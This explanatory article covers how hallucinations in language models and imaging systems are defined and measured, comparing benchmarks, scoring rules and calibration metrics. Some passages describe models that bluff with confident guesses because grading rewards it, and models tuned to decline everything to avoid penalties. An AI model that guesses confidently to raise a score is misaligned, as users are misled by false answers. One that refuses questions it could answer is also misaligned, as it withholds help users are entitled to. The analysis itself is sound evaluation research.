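# Measuring hallucination and faithfulness errors in language models and other generative systems

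## What counts as a hallucination, and against what is it judged?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is content from a generative system that looks plausible but is false or unsupported. A chatbot may give a wrong date of birth, a summarizer may add a detail that is not in the article, and an image program may draw a lesion into a healthy patient's brain scan. Because such content looks right, detecting it requires comparing the output with a reference, which may be the facts of the world, a document, the system's training data, or the object that was scanned. Researchers disagree about which reference to use, and the choice can determine whether an output counts as an error.

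### Language models and calibration

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation y, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Software produces an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers on a very large body of text to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result, called a base model, imitates the distribution of that text, including its errors and half-truths. In post-training, developers adjust the base model further to follow instructions and answer questions, often using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. They usually hope to reduce false answers at this stage too, but the target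 is now a score instead of a match with real text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it places on the errors. This formula does not refer to truth. In May 2025 they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

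A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. Accuracy is a separate property. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays would also be calibrated, but it would be wrong 364 times in 365 when it named a date.

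The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. The constant 70% model gets a perfect score of zero. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gives the same model 0.21, and a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can get a lower, better score.

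Measuring a model's confidence in free-form answers takes an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on this measure. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did having the model write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers attribute the base models' calibration to pretraining, since if a model were 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce the pretraining loss. Post-training generally applies no such pressure, and developers rarely publish how well calibrated the resulting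 models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine reports on major model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A generative image model, like a language model, is a probability distribution, over images rather than words, and each output is a draw from it. A generated brain scan can therefore look entirely typical without showing any real person's brain.

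### Factuality and faithfulness

Early work on translation and summarization judged output against the supplied text, so a true detail could count as a hallucination if the text didn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summarizer, an early GPT model, wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 mayoral election. Most of this is wrong. The year is correct, but it doesn't appear in the article. The model presumably got it from its training data, and the journalist who wrote the human summary also included it.

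So "2016" is correct when judged against the world but an error when judged against the article. A factuality error is a statement that is false of the world, and a faithfulness error is content that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. If the model had repeated 2001, its answer would have been faithful to the prompt but factually wrong.

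| Output | Supplied text | True of the world? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The election was in 2016 | Gives no year | Yes | Faithfulness only |
| The candidate is Zac Goldwin | Names Zac Goldsmith | No | Both |
| Google dates from 1998 | Gives 2001 | Yes | Faithfulness only |
| Google dates from 2001 | Gives 2001 | No | Factuality only |

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a summary should be penalized for adding true information that is not in the article, but they accepted background knowledge if it was correct. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allowed that such additions could improve summaries. However, over 90% of the material that the summarizers of 2020 added from outside the article was wrong. Although those systems are long obsolete, a test that accepts true additions still needs some way to check them that doesn't rely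 on the article.

Maynez and colleagues also introduced to summarization a distinction based on where the hallucinated material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material that is in the document, while extrinsic ones bring in material from outside. Later surveys changed the wording. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot verify. This changes how some errors are classified. Maynez and colleagues class "Goldwin" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article, but under the later wording it looks intrinsic because it conflicts with "Goldsmith".

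### HalluLens, PRISM and the question of confidence

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to separate hallucination from factuality altogether in *HalluLens*, a benchmark built largely at Meta. They argue that factuality requires an authority outside the model, which has to keep up with events and is sometimes itself controversial. They judge hallucination against what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input or are unsupported by it, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. The stray "2016", which is extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definitions, is therefore intrinsic under these.

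Under this definition, a false answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues therefore class TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as mainly a factuality test. They separate hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) has since adopted the distinction.

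Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so HalluLens draws its questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The grader still compares each answer with a Wikipedia page, much as a factuality test would, so in practice the distinction between hallucination and factual error affects the choice of questions more than the marking. Kalai and colleagues keep the broader definition of hallucination as plausible falsehood. They point out that if the training data contained only truths, any factual error would also lack grounding in those data. Real training data contain many falsehoods, and the definitions disagree when a model repeats one.

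Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, sort errors by presumed cause instead. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, under four headings:

- Knowledge missing: the model's parameters lack the information, as with news from after its training.
- Knowledge error: the parameters hold wrong or outdated information.
- Reasoning error: the necessary facts are present and the model combines them badly.
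- Instruction-following error: knowledge and reasoning suffice, but the output breaks an explicit constraint, such as a length limit.

The designers built each item to provoke one kind of failure, so failures are classified by the item rather than by examining the model. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the score, so using a forbidden comma raises it, as does inventing a date. The benchmark also includes, under knowledge error, 471 TruthfulQA questions that HalluLens would not treat as evidence of hallucination. The four categories don't seem to measure a single trait. Model rankings on knowledge errors have a correlation of 0.68 with rankings on reasoning errors but only 0.26 with rankings on instruction following, which makes an average over all four hard to interpret.

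Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define hallucination much more narrowly, as a claim that is false in a specified reference world. Under this definition, a software agent hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that isn't on a web page, but makes a planning error if it describes the page correctly and then picks a poor action.

Definitions also differ on whether an error must be confident or plausible to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination this way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so. The distinction matters partly because confidence can affect how readers respond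 to an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that the standard categories compare a text with a reference and ignore the reader, so a hedged falsehood that she discounts gets the same label as a confident one that she acts on.

Kim and colleagues classify a model's wrong answers by asking the question again in other words, with other instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. If any variant brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they record expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. The labels settle after about ten paraphrases, so the test is practical to run. The third rule seems too generous, because a confident falsehood in reply to the original question is not counted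 if the model hedged on a variant that the user never saw, and one of the instruction variants explicitly invites "I don't know".

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) set a stricter standard in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They count a statement as a hallucination if it has no qualifying language and a human expert finds it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination if it lacks an adequate source, while a false statement with a suitable caveat may not count as one.

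### Image reconstruction

Software computes an image from a scanner's measurements. To save time or radiation, operators often record too few measurements to determine the image, so many different images fit the same data. A neural network trained on earlier scans fills in the rest with what is typical, which may be false. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe structures that come from the network's prior expectations and that the measurements could not have produced. When there is no true image for comparison, as is often the case, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, accept judging a structure by whether the measurements support it. They count only additions as hallucinations and call the erasure of a real lesion an "illusion",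 although other imaging researchers include omissions. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, think that what counts as a hallucination depends on the application, and they trace some of these errors to incomplete measurements. They also cite a clinical study of accelerated brain MRI in which image quality matched or beat the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, while 84.8% contained new artifacts, not all of them strictly hallucinations.

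### Four choices behind every rate

A hallucination rate depends on the reference used to judge the output, the unit counted, the denominator, and how abstentions such as "I don't know" are treated.

Liu and colleagues ask test designers to name the reference, such as the world or a document, and to state what the model can see and which source takes priority when two conflict. Their scheme marks each claim true, false or unknown, and counts only false claims as hallucinations. The year "2016", which the article doesn't mention, is therefore a hallucination only if the designer treats the article as complete, so that anything it omits is false. Otherwise the claim is unknown.

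Errors can be counted per answer or per claim. The Goldwin summary makes roughly four claims: that Goldwin is a Conservative MP, that he seeks Labour's nomination, that the office is mayor of London, and that the election is in 2016. The summary counts as one error out of one if the unit is the whole answer. If the unit is the claim, it has two factuality errors or three faithfulness errors out of four.

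A model's hallucination rate depends on whether its wrong answers are divided by the answers it gives or by the questions it is asked. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. One answers all of them and gets 45 wrong, while the other declines 80, answers 20 and gets 9 wrong. Both have a rate of 45% per answer given, but the rates per question asked are 45% and 9%. HalluLens divides by answers given on its short factual questions and reports refusals separately.

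Whether a model should abstain depends on the question. HalluLens treats a refusal as a fault when the answer was probably in the training data, and as the correct response when the question is about an animal or product that does not exist. Many general benchmarks don't make this distinction. Kalai and colleagues observe that they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

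## How are hallucinations scored when the answer is short and the model may decline?

The simplest tests of factual knowledge use questions with one short answer, such as a date or a surname. The model usually has to answer from memory, without searching the web. A grader, often another language model (a judge model), compares the reply with a reference answer and marks it as correct, wrong or an abstention. A judge model is more practical than exact text matching because it can accept "March 14th" when the reference answer is "14 March". This gives c correct answers, w wrong answers and n abstentions, which add up to N, the number of questions.

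### From TruthfulQA to AA-Omniscience

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, many about popular misconceptions. It counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The paper therefore also reports how many replies were both truthful and informative.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and uses the three outcomes above. Its summary figure is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempts:

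F = 2c / (N + c + w)

This only mildly discourages guessing. One more attempt raises the expected F if its chance of being right is above about F/2, so a model with an F of 0.7 gains by answering whenever it is more than about 35% confident. In 2025 Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified*, 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA with duplicates removed, wrong reference answers corrected and topics better balanced.

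Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, launched a harder test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The headline score is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, and a declined question counts as zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models at launch scored only slightly above zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score, and the leader had 13. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have ranked fifth with a score of 0.

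Scores rose quickly, and by the time of GPT-5.5, the top score that Artificial Analysis listed on the original test was 33. In October 2026, version 1.1 dropped the published questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools. Most models score lower on it because the questions are harder, so results from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also compares scores on the public and private questions in the new set. Across 86 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores are on average 0.2 points lower, so there is no sign that models had memorized the public questions.

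### Four figures from the same answers

Suppose we ask three models 100 questions each. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Model B gets 65 right and 35 wrong, and declines none. Model C gets 95 right and 4 wrong, and declines one.

| Figure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Wrong answers per question | w / N | 10% | 35% | 4% |
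| Wrong answers per attempt | w / (c + w) | 14% | 35% | 4% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | w / (N − c) | 25% | 100% | 80% |

By accuracy, B is better than A. The other three figures favor A, which makes far fewer errors and knows almost as much.

The AA-Omniscience rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Partly correct answers count in the denominator but not as errors. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often a user will meet a false answer. In 100 questions, C answers 95 correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 1, so its rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If C answered that one correctly too, its rate would rise to 100%, even though it would make no more errors than before.

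A low rate is equally hard to interpret without the accuracy, because a program that always declines has a rate of 0%. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

Press reports often get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers over total answers, but gives one model 54% accuracy and an 88% rate, which can't both be shares of the same total. The rate is actually the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. Out of every 100 questions, this model failed to get 46 right and gave wrong answers to about 40 of those. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* handled a similar figure better, reporting a 91% rate for that model on the original test and warning readers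 that this did not mean 91% of all its answers were false.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why models still hallucinate after post-training. (They also prove a lower bound on errors after pretraining, but the argument about grading does not depend on it.)

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score. If its best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is p for answering and zero for declining. Even a birthday chosen at random has an expected score of 1/365. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

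Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first always signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. The second is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, and it scores higher on every test that marks answers only as right or wrong. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to end up with the second. The paper likens models to students who bluff in an exam, except that students also learn outside school that confident errors have bad consequences.

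The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten also use judge models, which sometimes mark wrong but convincing answers as correct, and this further rewards guessing.

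The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker. It does not show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive, and the paper has no experiment showing that changing the scoring reduces hallucination. Still, the incentive is real, and a developer who trains for such scores seems unlikely to get a model that declines often.

### A stated confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

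This penalty makes t the break-even point. A model that answers with probability p of being correct expects

p · 1 − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points. Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the term pt cancels from both sides, which leaves p > t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even confidence would be two thirds.

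If the invented models gave the same answers as before, their scores would be:

| Threshold t | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 | −40 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −30 | −250 | 59 |

At t = 0.75, A scores 60 − 3 × 10 = 30 and B scores 65 − 3 × 35 = −40. A model's score is negative when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is below t. A is right on 86% of its attempts, so its score is positive at t = 0.75 but negative at t = 0.9.

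The ranking of A and B reverses at a penalty of one fifth of a point, or t = 1/6. To see why, suppose B is A with the abstentions replaced by guesses. B then makes 30 guesses and gets 5 right, or one in six, so guessing improves its score only if the threshold is below 1/6.

The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each error, so it has the same form as this proposal with t = 0.5. Many exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention the Indian JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

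They propose two changes from earlier tests with penalties. First, the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others, so neither is best overall. Second, the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on should include the penalties. They argue that another specialized hallucination test would have little effect if dozens of other tests continued to reward guessing.

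When the threshold t is stated, the best policy, whatever the value of t, is to answer if the probability of being correct is above t and otherwise decline. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by asking the same questions under several thresholds and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong at each. The model never has to state a probability, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain".

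### Objections to the threshold

Any particular value of t is somewhat arbitrary. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, and a general benchmark isn't tied to one kind of user. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application, but argue that a stated threshold still allows objective grading, even if someone picked it at random, because every model is given the rules and can adapt to them. This seems right for ranking models, but a buyer still has to decide which threshold resembles her own use.

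More seriously, a model can follow the instruction only if it can judge well how likely it is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in post-training often damages this ability. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. At t = 0.75 it will answer all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). A defender of the remedy can answer that the test should expose this fault, which gives a developer who trains for the score a reason to fix it. Whether training would fix it is an empirical question, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated.

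Penalties could also encourage too much caution. On a hard test, a developer can raise a negative score to zero by making the model decline everything, but the model would then refuse users' questions that it could have answered. Testing at several thresholds guards against this better than a single fixed penalty does, because wrong answers carry no penalty at t = 0, so a model that still declines there only loses points it could have earned.

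The three outcomes are also crude. A date off by a day is penalized as much as one off by a century, and a helpful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn" fits none of the categories neatly. Kalai and colleagues concede this and call their scheme a "false trichotomy", which they think is still better than a choice between right and wrong. That defense is reasonable for short questions with a single answer, but the scheme suits other tasks less well. For example, they suggest adding thresholds to SWE-bench, but a developer can often discover a bad software patch by running the tests, whereas someone who asks for a birthday usually has no such check. A wrong attempt may therefore do much less harm in programming, so the threshold t should be much lower there too.

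### Results for the models of autumn 2026

The table gives results on AA-Omniscience version 1.1. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded published numbers. For example, accuracy minus the net score gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model and effort setting | Net score | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience rate | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
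| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | 11% | about 4 or 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | about 48% | 4% | about 2 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The row for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 comes from the leaderboard, which lists this configuration as "Max, Default Fallback". The other rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on October 28, which also reports a rate of 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% at maximum effort and the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2.

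The problem with model C also arises when comparing Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable answers more questions correctly than Opus and gives fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but its hallucination rate is higher, so someone who compared only hallucination rates would choose Opus.

Choosing between Fable and Google's Carbon is harder. Out of every 100 questions, Fable answers about 21 more correctly than Carbon and about 7 or 8 more incorrectly. If the models kept giving the same answers, Carbon would score higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded roughly three times the reward for a correct one, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.75. This estimate is approximate because of rounding. Fable is probably the better choice for users who can easily check answers, but there is a good case for Carbon if they can't.

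News reports disagree about Carbon's hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure than Artificial Analysis's 11%. It doesn't state the effort setting, and it presents the figure as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but the October article ranks it second, behind Argon. The effort setting probably explains these differences. The leaderboard gives Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort, the lowest of any model, while the October figure of 11% is for high effort. Both rates are percentages of the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly, not of all questions.

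### How much leaderboards now reward abstaining

Mainstream rankings have moved somewhat toward scoring abstention, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists quote widely. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 4% of the index to "non-hallucination", meaning 100% minus the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, and 8% to accuracy on the same test. In October the weights rose to 5% and 10%.

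That 5% probably decided first place on the index in late October, when Carbon had 59 points and Opus 5.5 had 58. On the published weights, the two AA-Omniscience components together put Carbon about 1.2 points ahead of Opus. If the whole 15% had gone to accuracy, they would have put Opus about 1.1 points ahead, enough to reverse the overall order. This supports the view that scoring rules matter to developers, since a model that often declines would have lost first place to one that guesses more if only accuracy had counted.

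The index can still lower a model's score for learning a correct answer, a flaw that an explicit penalty would avoid. Model C earns 9.5 of the 10 points for accuracy and 1 of the 5 for non-hallucination, 10.5 in all. If it learned the answer to the one question it had declined, it would earn 9.6 for accuracy and nothing for non-hallucination, so its total would fall by 0.9 points. The same change would raise its AA-Omniscience net score from 91 to 92.

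Other tests have changed less. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam that makes up 10% of the index, still gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis now runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is stricter about errors, but a model that declined the task would also get zero, so the test still doesn't reward abstaining when uncertain.

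## How are errors counted in long answers and in summaries of a given document?

A one-page biography may contain forty statements, most of them true, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong the way a birthday can. It also has no single reference answer, since two good biographies of the same person may share hardly any sentences. To score such a text, researchers usually split it into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and look for evidence on each. The evidence comes either from outside sources, usually found through a search engine, or from a document the user supplied, and most of the procedure is the same in both cases.

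### From three sentences to a percentage

Suppose a model writes this about the English fossil collector Mary Anning:

"Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She found the first complete plesiosaur skeleton in 1823, and the Geological Society of London made her a fellow. She sold ammonites to tourists for sixpence each."

The user had also supplied a museum leaflet, which is invented too. It gives Anning's place and year of birth, describes the plesiosaur without dating the find, and lists her price for an ammonite as sixpence. It also mentions that the Society did not admit women.

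First, a language model splits the text into claims, here seven. Second, it rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so that "she found it in 1823" becomes "Mary Anning found the first complete plesiosaur skeleton in 1823". Third, a program gathers evidence, by searching the web or by picking out the relevant passages of the leaflet. Fourth, a judge model or a smaller classifier compares each claim with the evidence:

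| Claim about Mary Anning | Evidence from the web | Evidence from the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace was Lyme Regis | Supported | Supported |
| Her birth year was 1799 | Supported | Supported |
| She found the first complete plesiosaur | Supported | Supported |
| She found it in 1823 | Supported | Not found |
| The Geological Society made her a fellow | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| She sold ammonites to tourists | Supported | Supported |
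| She charged sixpence each | Not found | Supported |

The fifth step turns the verdicts into a score. The web supports five of the seven claims, for a score of 71%. The leaflet also supports five, but not the same five. The year 1823 is only a faithfulness error, like the "2016" in the Goldwin summary.

The error rate depends on the unit counted, as it did for the Goldwin summary. In the web column, two of the seven claims lack support (29%), one of the seven is false (14%), two of the three sentences contain a problem (67%), and the one answer is faulty (100%).

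How the text is split into claims also affects the score. If the splitter keeps the place and year of birth together, the find with its date, and the sales with their price, there are four claims, of which the web supports two, or 50%. If it splits more finely and adds "Mary Anning existed", "someone found a plesiosaur" and "someone sold ammonites", there are ten claims, of which the web supports eight, or 80%. The text is the same in all three cases. Wanner and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), found that scores on an actual test also depended on the splitting method. Jiang and colleagues, in *Core* (2024), showed that obvious or repetitive claims can inflate a text's score, and they propose counting only claims that are distinct and informative. Within one test, the same splitter processes every model's answers, which limits how much the choice of splitter can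 distort the rankings. Percentages from tests with different splitters are not comparable, even if both report "the share of unsupported claims".

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the rewriter replaces "she" with the wrong woman's name, it produces a false claim that the answer never contained. Splitting an answer into claims can hide errors as well. If an answer merges the lives of two people with the same name, each claim may be supported by a page about one of them, even though the combined biography matches neither person.

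### "Not found" and "false"

No page confirms or contradicts the sixpence claim, and such claims are a problem for every search-based test. Many tests label claims only as supported or unsupported, and count unsupported ones as errors. This overstates how much of the text is false, especially for obscure subjects, because some true facts about them can't be found by searching.

Counting only contradicted claims can instead make the error rate too low, because web pages are unlikely to contradict an invented detail about a little-known person. A model could invent many such details and still have a low error rate. Separating contradicted claims from claims without evidence, as in the true, false or unknown scheme of Liu and colleagues, at least lets readers see how much of the total rests on missing evidence. The problem is smaller when a document is supplied, because the checker has the whole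 document and the test is meant to find claims that are not in it.

### FActScore, SAFE and the reward for saying little

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the claim-by-claim method in its now familiar form in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split these into "atomic facts" and checked each fact against Wikipedia. With s supported and u unsupported facts, an answer scores

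P = s / (s + u)

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, scored 58%.

P measures precision, the share of what the model wrote that is correct, and doesn't account for what the model left out. A reply consisting only of "Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis" would score 100%, higher than the three-sentence answer. A model can avoid errors in short-answer tests by declining to answer, and in long answers by leaving things out, which is harder to notice because the reply still looks like an answer.

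Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford (2024) tried to fix this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their checker, SAFE, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search: a language model writes several queries for each fact, reads the results and decides whether they support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time, and when the researchers examined 100 disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. For the score, they added a measure of recall, based on the number K of supported facts that a reader would want:

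R = min(s / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

At K = 10, the Anning answer has P = 0.71 and R = 0.5, for a score of 0.59. The single-sentence reply has P = 1 but R = 0.1, for a score of 0.18. The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose K, and a person asking about Anning usually has no particular number of facts in mind. The researchers used 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of facts in the answers they had collected. The formula also weights all facts equally, so the sixpence counts as much as the plesiosaur.

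FActScore and LongFact are now too easy to separate strong models that can search. OpenAI reported hallucination rates for three GPT-5 models and the older o3 and o4-mini, all with browsing, on FActScore's prompts and two sets of questions from LongFact, which Wei and colleagues generated with GPT-4. The lowest rates were between 0.6% and 1.0%.

### Verifiers built for one kind of claim

Some claims are better checked with specialized tools than with a general search engine. *HALoGEN* (2025) has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific attribution and summarization, with an automatic verifier for each domain. Some verifiers are language models and others are ordinary programs. A program can look up an imported software package in a package index, or multiply the prime factors a model gives for a number, without having to judge wording. *HALoGEN* applies the verifiers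 to 150,000 outputs from 14 models and sorts the errors into three types by tracing them back to training data.

Programs can check only claims with a rigid form, but they make the labels much more trustworthy. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a study of which parts of a prompt trigger a false output, used only the domains checked by program so that its results would not depend on a judge model. *HALoGEN* acknowledges that its scores for the other domains can be no more reliable than the verifiers.

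### HalluHard: the source must exist and must support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by requiring models to cite a source for their factual assertions and by continuing each conversation for two more turns. A second language model plays the user and writes the follow-up questions. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding.

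Outside coding, *HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, the citation is incorrect, or the source doesn't support the claim. The benchmark's website illustrates the last kind of error with a sentence about SimpleQA, OpenAI's short-answer test. The sentence cites the right paper but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

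The judge, a small GPT-5 model, searches the web repeatedly and reads full documents, including PDFs. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims from each response, for at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model and domain. They dropped claim-by-claim checking for coding because a web search cannot find a function that the model defined a few lines earlier. Instead, the judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if any installation step, import or function call is invented.

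The table gives hallucination rates, per claim in the first three rows and per response in the fourth:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
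| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations tested. These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of search than of how the best current models perform.

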